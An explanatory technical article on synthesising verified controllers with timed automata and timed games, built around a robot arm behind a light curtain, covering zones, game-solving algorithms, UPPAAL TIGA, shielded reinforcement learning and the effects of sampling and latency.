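# Synthesising verified controllers for learned agents under hard real-time constraints

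## What would it mean to guarantee a learned controller's behaviour and its timing?

Controller synthesis is the automatic construction of a control strategy from a mathematical model of a system and a specification of what that system must and must not do. When the construction succeeds, the strategy comes with a proof that every behaviour the model allows under it satisfies the specification. In real-time synthesis, the specification also covers timing, because a correct command can still cause an accident if it arrives late. The subject grew out of control engineering and automata theory, and its founding papers date from the 1990s. Learned controllers are difficult to fit into this approach because training produces them from experience, without a proof that they satisfy a specification.

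### Plants, controllers and policies

The *plant* is the physical or software system to be controlled, together with the modelled part of its surroundings. The *controller* observes the plant and issues commands to it. Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis (1995), in *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems*, use an aeroplane as an example. The good behaviours are flights that leave the departure point and reach the destination within some time interval, with all the passengers still alive. The controller might switch the engines on and off or increase the fuel consumption. The synthesis problem is to find a controller whose interaction with the plant produces only good behaviours, or to show that no such controller exists.

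A learned controller, or *policy*, is a trained mapping from observations to actions, usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of the plant, picks an action and receives a numerical reward or penalty. Over many trials, often in simulation, an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* that constructing controllers algorithmically is hard for all but the simplest systems. Reinforcement learning copes with complex and random dynamics, but it optimises the policy's average performance.

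An average is the wrong measure for some machines, such as a robot arm that works behind a light curtain, a row of beams that detects when somebody walks through. The accident to prevent is a person being within reach of the arm while it is moving. A person takes more than 5 time units to get from the curtain to within reach of the arm, and the arm takes between 1 and 2 time units to stop after a brake command. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) lists the inertia of robotic arms among the ordinary causes of delay in control systems.

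Suppose a controller sends the brake command 0.5 time units after the curtain trips in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, and after 4.5 time units in the remaining case. Its average latency is only 0.5004, but in the slow case the arm comes to rest between 5.5 and 6.5 time units after the trip, and by then the person may have reached it. A *hard deadline* is a time limit whose violation, however rare, counts as a system failure. This controller misses a hard deadline in the slow case, so it fails no matter how fast its other 9,999 responses are.

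### Timed automata

*A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) provides the standard model for such problems. A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with a finite set of real-valued clocks. Alur and Dill compare the clocks to stopwatches that one can start and check independently, although they all run at the same rate.

The machine's discrete states are its *locations*, and edges lead from one location to another. Each edge has an action name and may have a *guard*, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the automaton takes the edge. It may also have a *reset*, which sets one or more clocks to 0. A location may have an *invariant*, a condition on the clocks that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there. An invariant therefore limits how long the automaton can wait, whereas a guard only permits it to take an edge. *Model Checking Real-Time Systems*, a handbook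 chapter by Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues (2018), includes invariants in its definition and explains that the 1994 definition instead used a condition on infinite runs to make events happen eventually.

The robot arm needs two clocks. Clock x measures the time since the curtain tripped, and clock y measures the time since the brake command. The arm starts in the location Working, with nobody past the curtain.

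| From | Action | Guard | Reset | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | trip | none | x := 0 | Approach |
| Approach | brake | none | y := 0 | Braking |
| Approach | enter | x > 5 | none | Danger |
| Braking | stop | y ≥ 1 | none | Stopped |
| Braking | enter | x > 5 | none | Danger |
| Stopped | enter | x > 5 | none | Occupied |

The controller decides only when to brake. Braking has the invariant y ≤ 2 and the stop edge has the guard y ≥ 1, so the arm may come to rest at any moment between 1 and 2 time units after the command. The guard x > 5 means that a person may be within reach from then on, but need not come. Occupied is harmless because the arm is at rest, and Danger is the bad state.

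A full state of the automaton consists of a location and a value for every clock. A *run* alternates between delays, during which all clocks advance by the same amount, and actions, which take no time. One run of the arm goes as follows.

1. From Working, with x = 0 and y = 0, the automaton waits 7.3 time units. The curtain trips, and the state is Approach with x = 0 and y = 7.3.
2. After a delay of 1.5 the controller brakes: Braking, x = 1.5, y = 0.
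3. After a delay of 1.6 the arm stops: Stopped, x = 3.1, y = 1.6.
4. After a delay of 2.4 the person comes within reach: Occupied, x = 5.5, y = 4.0.

If the controller brakes at x = 4 instead, the arm may stop after exactly 1 time unit, at x = 5, and nobody gets hurt. But the arm may still be moving 1.2 time units after the command, when x = 5.2, and if a person enters at that moment, the run ends in Danger. A guarantee has to cover both runs, because the same controller with the same reaction time can produce either.

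The definition treats time as dense, so events may occur at any real-valued moment. Alur and Dill considered models in which time advances in whole ticks. These are easier to handle, but the size of the tick, and therefore the accuracy, is fixed in advance. Maler and his co-authors count only runs whose delays add up to infinity, which excludes runs that fit infinitely many steps into a finite stretch of time. Otherwise, a controller could keep x below 5 for ever and "prevent" the accident by never letting the person arrive.

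An engineer can also mistakenly use an invariant to express a requirement that should be checked. In UPPAAL, a widely used tool for timed automata, an invariant restricts what the modelled system can do, and the documentation distinguishes it from a safety property, which the tool checks. If an engineer attached the condition x ≤ 5 to Braking as an invariant, the model would contain no run in which the arm is still moving when the person arrives. Every check would then succeed, even if the real brake were too slow to stop the arm in time.

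### What the controller must achieve, and who finds it

Most of the theory concerns two kinds of objective. A *safety objective* requires that the system never enter a bad state, which here is Danger. A *reachability objective* requires that the system enter a goal state in every run that the controller's choices leave possible. For example, the arm must reach Stopped after every trip of the curtain. Cassez, Larsen and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers*, justify this strictness by treating the surroundings as an opponent, which does not imply that the person at the light curtain wants to be hit. The controller does not determine what the surroundings do, so it should be correct whatever they do.

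Neither objective is enough alone, because an arm that never moves satisfies the safety objective, and one that stops a minute after the person has arrived satisfies the reachability objective. A hard deadline partly solves this by ruling out late stops. It can be expressed as a safety objective by treating "still moving, and x greater than 5" as a bad state. This is slightly stricter than the objective above, since it forbids a late stop even when nobody is there.

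Given a model and an objective, one can ask two questions. The first, *checking* or verification, is whether an existing controller meets the objective. Alur and Dill give the example of a railway crossing, modelling the train, the gate and the controller each as a timed automaton. The train signals its approach more than 2 minutes before it enters the crossing. The controller waits 1 minute and then sends the command to lower the gate, which closes in less than 1 further minute, so the gate is down before the train arrives. The safety property, that the gate is closed whenever the train is inside, does not mention time, but it fails if one discards the timing constraints, because nothing then ensures that the gate closes before the train enters.

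*Synthesis* constructs a controller rather than checking an existing one. *Controller Synthesis for Timed Automata*, by Asarin, Maler and colleagues, describes the task as restricting a timed automaton so that all its remaining behaviours have the desired property. It adds that a real-time controller, unlike an untimed one, can choose to do nothing and let time pass. For the robot arm, the rule "brake at x = 4" fails the check, with the run into Danger as the counterexample. Synthesis would instead solve a game between the controller and its surroundings to find all the states from which braking can still prevent the accident.

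### Three kinds of assurance

Engineers say "guarantee" about claims of very different strength, and for learned controllers the differences decide almost everything.

A proof relative to a model covers every run of that model, including runs that no one has simulated, however improbable. It gives no failure rate because no run of the model fails. The guarantee carries over to the real system only if the model's assumptions hold there. If the real brake sometimes takes 2.5 time units and the model doesn't allow for that, the proof is still valid for the model but doesn't guarantee the real arm's behaviour.

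A *statistical guarantee* uses sampled runs to bound the probability of failure at a stated confidence. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). Setting this to 0.01 gives p ≈ 4.6/n. A million runs without a failure therefore support the claim, with 99% confidence, that fewer than about 5 runs in a million fail. Brorholt and colleagues report intervals of this size, from 99.9995% to 100% safe, for a cruise control, a voltage converter and an oil pump. In each case a *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, supervised the agent. They evaluated the shields with an agent that chose actions at random, because a trained agent might behave well most of the time and rarely test the shield.

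These results are strong evidence, but not a proof. At 1,000 trips of the light curtain per day, 4.6 failures per million would still allow an accident about every 217 days. The bound also assumes that the sampled runs resemble actual operation. When the runs come from a simulator, as they did here, the statistical guarantee depends on a model just as the proof does, and it covers less of that model. However, it can take much less time to obtain. For a simulated bouncing ball, the same researchers needed 41 hours to compute a shield that is safe by construction, and 19 minutes to compute one from samples, for which they could offer only statistical evidence.

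An arm that has worked for three months without hurting anyone provides *test experience without a bound*. Engineers need such experience because it finds faults. But they can't derive a probability from it if they don't know how often the curtain tripped, whether the trips were typical, or whether someone retrained the policy partway through.

### Why penalties do not produce proofs

An obvious way to make a learned controller safe is to punish unsafe acts during training. If each violation costs K, the agent minimises

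expected operating cost + K × expected number of violations.

This expression penalises accidents but does not forbid them. In one experiment by Brorholt and his co-authors, an agent had to keep a simulated ball bouncing for 120 seconds by deciding every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it. Each hit carried a penalty of 1, and letting the ball stop bouncing carried a penalty of 1,000. The learned strategy needed only about 48 hits on average but was still unsafe. Minimising the expected penalty can lead to such a result. If one extra hit would remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of the ball stopping, it adds a penalty of 1 and saves an expected 0.1, so the policy with the lowest expected penalty takes the risk.

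The same researchers tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on five systems and found that higher values improved safety without guaranteeing it. Even a very large penalty K can't guarantee safety, because the algorithm estimates expected costs from a finite number of trials, and an accident that never occurred in training adds nothing to the estimate. Some penalised policies may be perfectly safe, but training does not show which ones, and a proof would need a separate argument about all runs.

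### From the model to the machine

A synthesis proof depends on its model, as a toy problem from Cassez and colleagues shows. A juggler must keep two plates spinning on sticks while a mosquito occasionally touches one, which shortens the time it stays stable. If the mosquito stays away for at least 2 seconds after each touch, a synthesis tool finds a strategy under which no plate ever falls. If it may return after 1 second, no such strategy exists. Both results are correct, and finding out which one applies to a given room requires observation.

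The robot arm example depends on its model in the same way. A brake command at x = 2.8 is early enough for the modelled brake, which stops the arm by 4.8, but too late for a worn one that needs 2.5 time units and stops it at 5.3. The automaton has no edge for a second person who walks in behind the first, and it replaces the arm's continuous motion, which differential equations would describe, with a single interval. It also doesn't model how a controller reaches its decision. A synthesised rule may need only the current location and two clock readings, while a large neural network might work from camera images, take time to compute its answer, and contain far more parameters than anyone can inspect.

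A synthesis proof concerns a model and a strategy computed from that model. How much of the proof still holds when the controller is a large network not derived from the model, or when the model omits part of the world in which the controller acts?

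## How does a timed game produce a controller?

Even with a single clock, a timed automaton has infinitely many states, because the clock's value can be any non-negative real number. The algorithms for solving games on finite graphs examine states one after another, so they need a finite description of the clock values. Alur and Dill introduced such a description along with the timed automaton.

### Regions

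Guards and invariants compare clocks only with whole numbers (an engineer who needs a limit of 2.5 can count in half units). For each clock x, let c_x be the largest number with which the model compares it. A *region* is a set of clock readings that agree on the following points:

- the whole-number part of each clock, except that all values of x above c_x count as the same;
- which of the clocks at or below their largest constant show exactly a whole number;
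- the order of the fractional parts of those clocks.

The order of the clocks' fractional parts determines which clock reaches its next integer first. From x = 2.6 and y = 0.3, x reaches 3 before y reaches 1, but from x = 2.3 and y = 0.6, y reaches 1 first. Two readings in the same region allow the same actions, and as time passes they move through the same regions in the same order. A finite graph of regions can therefore represent the infinite set of states.

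A single clock with largest constant c has 2c + 2 regions: the c + 1 whole numbers from 0 to c, the c open intervals between them, and everything above c. In the robot-arm model the largest constants are 5 for x and 2 for y, which gives 12 and 6 regions for the clocks taken separately, and 72 combinations. In 10 of these combinations both clocks lie strictly between whole numbers, and the order of the fractional parts splits each of the 10 into three. The arm therefore has 92 regions in each location, before invariants rule any out. For n clocks Alur and Dill proved the general upper bound

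n! · 2ⁿ · ∏ (2c_x + 2),

where the product runs over all the clocks. It gives 576 for the arm, which is generous but harmless.

The number of regions grows quickly. If the engineer changes the model's time unit from seconds to milliseconds, the constants become 5,000 and 2,000, and the same arm has about 60 million regions per location. Adding clocks increases the number even more, since each one multiplies both the product and the number of possible orders. For ten clocks, each with a largest constant of 10, the bound is about 10²³.

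### Zones and difference bound matrices

Most regions in such a graph never need separate treatment. A *zone* is a set of clock readings described by bounds on clocks and on differences between clocks. The zone y ≤ 2 and x − y ≤ 3, which is the important one for the robot arm, contains 61 of the 92 regions.

Software stores a zone as a *difference bound matrix*. It adds an extra clock that is always 0, so that a bound on x becomes a bound on the difference x − 0 and every constraint has the same form. Each entry is the upper bound on the difference r − c, where r is the row's clock and c is the column's clock. The zone above has this matrix:

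| | minus 0 | minus x | minus y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 |
| x | ≤ 5 | ≤ 0 | ≤ 3 |
| y | ≤ 2 | ≤ 2 | ≤ 0 |

The bound x ≤ 5 follows from x − y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2, although the description of the zone did not state it. A shortest-path algorithm finds all such implied bounds in time proportional to the cube of the number of clocks. Two descriptions of the same zone then produce the same matrix, so the program can compare zones entry by entry.

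Each operation that a game solver needs is then a short edit to the matrix, followed by another round of tightening. To let time pass, the program deletes the upper bounds on individual clocks. To go back in time, it lowers their lower bounds to 0. To go back through a reset of y, it keeps only the readings with y = 0 and then discards all information about y. A matrix for ten clocks has 121 entries whether the constants are 10 or 10,000.

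Cutting one zone out of another can leave a shape that is not a zone, so the program has to keep a list of zones, which Geeraerts, Herbreteau and colleagues (2025) call a federation. These lists can grow long, and much of the engineering in this field goes into keeping them short.

### The game

Maler and colleagues turned the timed automaton into a game by dividing its actions between the controller and the environment. In the robot-arm model, the controller controls only brake, and the environment controls trip, stop and enter. In every state, the controller either issues a command or waits. The players do not take turns, so if the controller is set to brake in 2 time units, it must be able to handle anything the environment can do before then.

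Their example shows why doing nothing can be the best move. A runner needs e₁ seconds to reach a junction, e₂ more to reach either of two bridges, and e₃ to get from there to the finish. She wins if she arrives in less than c seconds. Her opponent must block one of the bridges within the first d seconds. If the runner picks a bridge first, the opponent blocks that one. She should therefore wait at the junction until the opponent has blocked a bridge, and she is sure to win if and only if max(d, e₁) + e₂ + e₃ < c.

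For safety and reachability objectives in this kind of game, if any strategy wins, then so does one that depends only on the current location and clock values, as Cassez and colleagues explain in their tutorial. Such a strategy is easier to implement than one that depends on everything that has happened so far.

### Working backwards from the objective

The central operation computes the *controllable predecessors* of a set X, the states from which the controller can make sure that the play gets into X at the next step. Cassez, David and colleagues write it as follows in *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games* (2005), with X̄ for the states outside X:

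π(X) = Pred_t( X ∪ cPred(X), uPred(X̄) ).

Here cPred(X) is the set of states from which some controller action leads directly into X, and uPred(X̄) is the set from which some environment action leads outside X. Pred_t(G, B) is the set of states from which the passage of time alone leads into G without touching B at any point, including the start and end. In words, the controller can wait until the play is in X or the controller can jump into X, and the environment cannot take the play outside X up to and including that moment.

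For a reachability objective, the algorithm starts with W₀ = the goal states and repeats

Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ ∪ π(Wₙ)

until nothing new appears. The set Wₙ contains the states from which the controller can force a visit to the goal within n steps. For a safety objective, it starts with all the states that are not bad and removes those from which the controller cannot stay inside:

Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ ∩ π(Wₙ).

The final set is the *winning region*. For a safety objective, this is the largest set of states that the controller can keep the system in for ever. The reachability computation finds a least fixed point, and the safety computation finds a greatest fixed point.

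The safety case has to account for waiting, because a controller may be able to avoid bad states without ever acting. Asarin and colleagues use separate operators for the states in which the controller can safely act and those in which it can safely do nothing. Doing nothing is acceptable only if it stays safe forever, or until a moment at which the controller has a safe action. When the environment has to move because time cannot advance, the controller's inaction counts as a safe action.

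Both computations stop after finitely many rounds. If the largest constant in the model is k, every Wₙ is a union of zones whose bounds do not exceed k, and only finitely many such unions exist. The sets only grow in one computation and only shrink in the other, so they must eventually stop changing. Maler and colleagues extract the strategy during the computation. Whenever a state enters the winning set, the strategy prescribes the command or wait that put it there.

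Deciding whether the controller wins a timed game with a safety or reachability objective is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can build the region graph, which is exponentially large, and solve the finite game on it in time roughly proportional to its size. Every problem solvable in exponential time can also be translated efficiently into a timed game. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so timed games have none either, whether or not P equals NP. Checking whether a timed automaton can reach a given location is PSPACE-complete, which makes it no harder than solving a timed game and probably easier. In practice, the EXPTIME result means that no tool will handle all models with dozens of clocks, though a particular model may still be easy to solve. Engineers should therefore consider carefully whether they need each additional clock.

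### The robot arm, solved by hand

The arm must never enter Danger. The table shows the winning set in the two locations where it changes. Working, Stopped and Occupied stay in the set throughout.

| Round | Approach | Braking (y ≤ 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | every x | every x |
| 1 | x ≤ 5 | x − y ≤ 3 |
| 2 | x ≤ 3 | x − y ≤ 3 |
| 3 | x ≤ 3 | x − y ≤ 3 |

In Braking, the controller has nothing left to do. The environment can keep the arm moving until y reaches 2, which takes another 2 − y time units. A person can enter while the arm is moving if x + (2 − y) > 5, or equivalently x − y > 3, so a braking state is safe exactly when x − y ≤ 3. Both clocks advance at the same rate, so x − y stays constant during braking, and whether the braking is safe is already determined when the command is given. Round 1 also removes the states of Approach with x > 5, where a person can enter immediately.

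Round 2 works backwards through the brake edge. Braking sets y to 0, so it leads to a safe state exactly when x − 0 ≤ 3. When x is between 3 and 5, braking leads to a state that round 1 removed, and waiting only leads to x > 5, so those states are lost even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Round 3 changes nothing, because tripping the curtain always leads to Approach with x = 0, which is well inside the set.

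Asarin and colleagues ask for more than one winning strategy. Their algorithm returns the largest set of permitted choices that keeps the system safe, the *most permissive strategy*. For the arm it is short:

- in Approach with x < 3, wait or brake;
- in Approach with x = 3, brake;
- in every other winning state, wait, since the controller has no action there.

Any controller that picks its moves from this list is safe in the model, whether it brakes at once or uses all the time available. The rule assumes that the controller reads x exactly and acts without delay, which no real computer does.

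Reachability objectives generally have no most permissive strategy. Suppose the arm only had to stop eventually, with no deadline and nobody approaching. It would win by braking after 1 time unit, 1,000, or any other finite delay. A strategy that permits all these delays must always permit waiting, so a controller could follow it and never brake.

### When the environment has to help

Now take the requirement that the arm stop by x = 5 as a reachability objective. The goal consists of the states in Stopped with x ≤ 5, and the game starts in Approach with x = 0. (It cannot start in Working, because nobody may ever trip the curtain and the controller cannot make anyone do so.)

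Under the operator π, the controller loses from the start, even though the modelled brake always stops the arm within 2 time units. The only edge into Stopped is the stop edge, which belongs to the environment, so cPred of the goal is empty and no state of Braking joins the winning set. The 2005 paper assumes that environment actions can only spoil the game, so the environment may stay in Braking until y reaches the invariant's limit of 2 without taking the stop edge.

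Dahlsen-Jensen, Fievet and colleagues point out in *Controller Synthesis for Parametric Timed Games* (2025) that UPPAAL TIGA, the game-solving branch of UPPAAL, departs from the 2005 definition here. The tool makes the environment take an available action when an invariant is about to expire and the controller has no action of its own. They supply the missing theory, with an algorithm that finds the upper time limit of each invariant and keeps the part where an environment action is available and no controller action is. The controller may treat that part as a goal, provided nothing harmful can happen before it gets there or when the forced action occurs.

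In Braking, the forced set is G = {y = 2}. The harmful set is B = {x > 5}, where a stop comes too late and a person can enter. Cassez and colleagues proved that, when B is convex,

Pred_t(G, B) = (G↓ \ B↓) ∪ ((G ∩ B↓) \ B)↓,

where ↓ adds all earlier clock readings. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Every reading lies in B↓, since x exceeds 5 sooner or later if time simply runs on. The first part of the union is therefore empty.
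2. G ∩ B↓ is G itself, and removing B leaves y = 2 and x ≤ 5.
3. Going back in time from there gives y ≤ 2 and x − y ≤ 3.

The next step back, through the reset of y, gives x ≤ 3 in Approach. This is the same boundary as before, this time found automatically with a few matrix operations.

Whether an invariant forces an action can depend on a single boundary point. If the arm always took exactly 2 time units to stop, the engineer might write the guard y ≥ 2 on the stop edge and the invariant y ≤ 2 on Braking, which would force the stop at y = 2. With the invariant y < 2, the stop edge would never become available, so there would be no action the environment could be forced to take. Dahlsen-Jensen and colleagues therefore treat strict and non-strict bounds separately. Both solutions for the arm need the invariant y ≤ 2, because without an upper limit on braking time, nothing would force the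 arm to stop and every braking state would be unsafe.

### Searching forwards and backwards at once

Computing backwards from the objective wastes effort on states that the system can never reach. Model checkers had long avoided these states by searching forward from the initial state, but a forward search puts winning and losing clock values into the same zone. If the search starts in Approach with both clocks at 0, its first zone contains every later moment, including both x = 2, which is safe, and x = 4, which is lost. Cassez and colleagues show with a small example that treating each such zone as one position in a finite game gives the wrong winner.

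Their algorithm therefore stores, for every zone it has found, the subset shown so far to be winning. It explores forwards, and whenever a subset grows, it propagates the change back along the edges that led to that zone. For the arm's reachability game, with the forced stop counted, it could proceed as follows.

| Step | What the algorithm does | Known winning part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | starts in Approach and notes two edges to explore, brake and enter | nothing |
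| 2 | follows brake to Braking and notes stop and enter | nothing |
| 3 | follows stop to Stopped, which contains goal states | Stopped: x ≤ 5 |
| 4 | re-evaluates Braking | Braking: x − y ≤ 3 |
| 5 | re-evaluates Approach | Approach: x ≤ 3 |

The initial state, x = 0, now belongs to the winning part, so the algorithm stops without having followed either of the enter edges. Stopping early is safe because the algorithm treats the states at the far end of an edge as not yet winning until it explores them. If the initial state is not winning, the algorithm has to empty its list of unexplored edges to establish that.

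Cassez and colleagues added further shortcuts. The program discards any new zone that lies inside one it has already explored, and skips the remaining edges of a zone if the whole zone is already known to be winning. It can also propagate losing states backwards, as it does winning ones, and stop as soon as the initial state is among them. With one extra clock z and a time limit B, the method finds the shortest time within which the controller can guarantee success. With B = 5 for the arm, the winning starting values at x = 0 are z ≤ 3, so the guaranteed time is 5 − 3 = 2, which the controller achieves by braking immediately.

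In theory the algorithm is worse than solving the region graph directly, since zones overlap and it can re-examine one region many times. It did better than this suggests in experiments on a production cell, where a two-armed robot moves metal plates from a feed belt to a press and on to a departure belt. The controller does not choose when plates arrive. The models ranged from 2 plates and 4 clocks to 7 plates and 10 clocks. On a 2.8 GHz machine with 3 GB of memory, the basic version took 33.9 seconds and nearly 1.4 GB for 4 plates and ran out of memory at 5. With all the shortcuts, it solved 7 plates in 124 seconds and 319 MB. When the timing was set so that no strategy existed, 7 plates took 4,075 seconds, because early success was no longer possible.

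Two years later the same group had rewritten the program. Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues report in *Uppaal-Tiga* that the new version solved a 6-plate model in 0.05 seconds, where the old prototype had taken 12 seconds, and a 12-plate model, which the prototype could not solve, in 0.14 seconds. Much of the gain came from better handling of difference bound matrices, especially from merging several zones back into one. These figures are old, and a single family of models is weak evidence about others. But they show that a problem can be much easier than its worst-case bound suggests, which for ten clocks was 10²³ regions.

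To use the tool on the arm, an engineer draws the automaton, marks the edges that belong to the environment, and enters the query "control: A[] not Arm.Danger", where A[] means "in every run, always". Other queries ask for a controller that reaches a goal, or that reaches it while avoiding bad states. The tool prints a strategy as a list of rules for when to wait and when to take a particular edge, based on the clock values. If the controller cannot win, the tool prints a strategy for the environment instead, and reading it is often the quickest way to find errors in a model. Engineers have used the tool on an industrial oil-pump system.

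### Players who stop the clock

A controller must not be able to avoid Danger by keeping x below 5 for ever. A model can allow this by accident, for example through an edge that lets the controller poll a sensor in Approach any number of times without time passing.

Asarin and colleagues exclude this by restricting the models. Every cycle must include an edge that resets some clock and an edge that requires the same clock to have reached at least 1, so each trip round the cycle takes at least one time unit. The polling loop breaks this rule until the engineer gives it a clock of its own. The restriction is easy to check, but it rules out models in which events can follow each other arbitrarily quickly, as they can in some plants.

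Another approach accepts such models and changes the rules for winning. Geeraerts and colleagues compare three versions of the rules and illustrate the classical ones with a small game. The controller's goal is to take an edge that is available once x is above 0, and the environment has a loop that resets x to 0. Under the classical rules, a move is either an immediate action or a wait, so the environment can keep resetting x immediately and the controller can never take the edge. No physical environment could do this, since it would have to act infinitely often in no time.

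De Alfaro and co-authors proposed the *surprise semantics* in 2003 as a remedy. Both players secretly and simultaneously choose a delay and an action, and the player with the shorter delay moves. If the delays in an infinite run add up to a finite total, the controller wins the run only if it was responsible for finitely many of the moves. In the small game, it can now propose to act after 1/2 a time unit, then after 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. The environment can prevent it from acting only by choosing a shorter delay every time, which makes the environment responsible for the finite total. The controller's strategy depends on the round number, so the current state is no longer enough to determine its move, even for a reachability objective.

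The surprise semantics has a flaw that affects the robot arm. Once the arm is braking, the controller has no action left, but the rules still require it to propose a move. It can only propose a series of waits that fit into the time remaining before y = 2. If the environment accepts the wait in every round, time never gets past y = 2. The controller then loses because it made the moves, even though the environment failed to stop the arm.

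Geeraerts and colleagues repair this by letting a player who has no action available sit out. In Braking, only the environment moves, and if it does not stop the arm, it is the player blocking time. They also stop blaming a player who waits long enough to leave the current clock region. This matters for speed because the solver has to record who is to blame along with each state, and under the old rule that record broke simple zones into irregular pieces. In one of their examples, the new rule produces a single zone where the old one needed at least three.

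The result is an algorithm for *parity objectives*. The engineer gives each location a number, and a run is good if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Parity objectives can express safety and reachability, as well as requirements that neither can express, such as "the arm returns to work again and again". Geeraerts and colleagues believe that theirs is the first implementation for timed parity games. They tried the prototype only on artificial examples, and nobody has yet shown that it can handle an industrial model. Running time grew exponentially with the number of clocks and polynomially with the number of distinct guards. On one family of examples with a single clock, it grew linearly with the number of edges, which suggests that the zones were not being split.

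### Two events at the same instant

A timed game also needs a rule for what happens when the controller and the environment choose to act at the same moment. Dahlsen-Jensen and colleagues and the tutorial by Cassez and colleagues let the environment go first, because a controller that depends on winning ties is not reliable. Asarin and colleagues combine the two actions into one joint step, and the modeller has to specify the resulting state.

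In the robot-arm model, the arm can safely stop at exactly x = 5 because a person can enter only after that. If the guard is changed from x > 5 to x ≥ 5, a controller that brakes at x = 3 is no longer safe. The arm may stop and the person may enter at exactly x = 5, and the model does not guarantee that the stop happens first. The safe braking states are now those with x − y < 3, so the controller must give the brake command while x < 3. Since there is no last safe moment to do so, "wait as long as possible" is no longer a valid strategy.

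UPPAAL TIGA's own strategies can have the opposite problem. Under these strategies, the controller must wait until an action is recommended and then take it as soon as possible. Dahlsen-Jensen and colleagues describe a game in which the action is recommended only when x > 1. At x = 1 it is too early to act, and at any later moment the controller could have acted sooner, so no run can follow the strategy. They instead give the controller a target zone, such as 1 < x < 2, and let it act at any time inside that zone. If the zone has no upper limit, they add one a small positive time ε after the lower limit, so that the controller cannot delay the action forever.

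### Unknown constants

The main purpose of that work is to solve games in which some constants are still unknown. Suppose the arm's longest stopping time is a parameter b instead of 2. By the same hand calculation as before, a braking state is safe when x − y ≤ 5 − b, the command must come while x ≤ 5 − b, and the controller can win from x = 0 exactly when b ≤ 5. For a worn brake with b = 2.5, the command must come by x = 2.5. The engineer can use the same formula for every brake and see how much wear the design tolerates.

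Dahlsen-Jensen and colleagues compute such answers automatically for reachability objectives. Earlier algorithms returned only the parameter values for which the controller can win, or strategies with the as-soon-as-possible defect. Theirs returns both the values and a strategy, which it translates into a separate automaton that runs alongside the plant. They prove that, for every winning parameter value and every ε > 0, all runs of the combined system reach the goal. They also use IMITATOR, the parametric model checker in which they built the method, to check whether the combined system can still miss the goal. The procedure may never finish. Most questions about timed automata with parameters are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. They tested the method on models of production cells with 1 to 4 plates, far smaller than those that UPPAAL TIGA handles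 with fixed constants.

### Specifications that guess

Undecidability also appears without parameters if the specification becomes more expressive. In the games above, the objective refers to locations of the game automaton, so anyone who watches the run knows the current location. A specification can instead be a *nondeterministic* timed automaton, which can have several runs on the same sequence of events and accepts the sequence if at least one of them succeeds. Such an automaton can easily express requirements such as "some alarm occurs exactly 1 time unit after another", because it can guess which alarm to time.

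Lasota, Lehaut and colleagues (2026), in *One-Clock Synthesis Problems*, study games in which such an automaton decides who wins. In each round, a player called Timer picks a letter and a delay, and a player called Monitor answers with a letter. The problem has eight versions, depending on whose winning plays the automaton describes, which player needs a strategy, and whether that strategy must use finite memory. All eight are undecidable even when the automaton has only one clock, though for one version the proof uses a slightly richer automaton whose clock can also reset by itself on reaching 1. Earlier work had needed two clocks to prove undecidability for one of the versions, and there was some hope that the problem would be decidable with a single clock.

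In one of their examples, Monitor has a winning strategy that no controller with a fixed number of clocks can carry out. Timer picks only the moments, and Monitor answers each with a or b. Timer wins if the same letter ever occurs at two moments exactly 1 time unit apart. Monitor can always avoid this by checking what it played 1 time unit earlier, if anything, and playing the other letter. But this requires Monitor to remember every moment in the last time unit, and Timer can fit any number of moments into that interval.

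An engineer can avoid these results by writing the specification as a deterministic timed automaton, which has only one run on any sequence of events and can therefore become part of the game. Fixing the number of clocks in the controller beforehand is another option. For the version in which the automaton describes Timer's winning plays and Monitor needs a finite-memory controller, earlier research had shown that an algorithm can decide, for any given k, whether such a controller with at most k clocks exists.

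## What changes when the controller runs on a real computer?

The most permissive strategy for the robot arm lets the controller wait until x = 3 and then requires it to brake. A real computer cannot safely wait that long, because it reads its inputs at intervals, needs time to compute a command, and measures time in discrete ticks.

### The robot arm with sampling and latency

Suppose the controller reads the light curtain once every P time units, its *decision period*, and each command takes effect d time units after the reading that prompted it. The latency d includes the time the controller needs to compute the command, which for a neural network depends on the hardware. The readings are not synchronised with people's movements, so a person can reach the curtain at any point between two readings.

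In the worst case, somebody trips the curtain just after a sample. The controller detects this at the next sample, when x has almost reached P, and its command takes effect when x has almost reached P + d. The arm stops in time only if the command takes effect by x = 3, so the controller can guarantee safety exactly when P + d ≤ 3. If the sum is larger, some trips lead to a late command under any controller design.

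If the sum is smaller, the controller has some choice about when to brake. At a sample taken at x, it can brake, which takes effect at x + d, or it can decide again at the next sample, when braking would take effect at x + P + d. Waiting is therefore safe as long as x ≤ 3 − P − d.

| P | d | Latest sample at which the controller may wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | x = 2.85 |
| 1 | 0.5 | x = 1.5 |
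| 2 | 1 | x = 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | no safe strategy |

With P = 1 and d = 0.5, the controller must brake at any sample taken after x = 1.5, so the last sample at which it waits comes no later than x = 1.5. The next sample comes no later than x = 2.5, and the brake command takes effect no later than x = 3.

This rule assumes that the value of x is available to the controller. If the curtain signals only that somebody has tripped it, the first sample that shows the trip establishes that it happened since the previous sample, but not exactly when. At that first sample, x is at most 1 and the controller may wait. At the second, x can be anything up to 2, so the controller has to brake.

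A curtain that records the time of the trip gives the controller more information, but the clock may be wrong. If the clock ticks every 0.1 time units and both times are rounded down, the measured x can be almost 0.1 too small, so the limit on the measured x drops to 1.4. If the clock runs 1% slow, it shows 1.485 when the true value is 1.5, so this error alone lowers the limit to 1.485.

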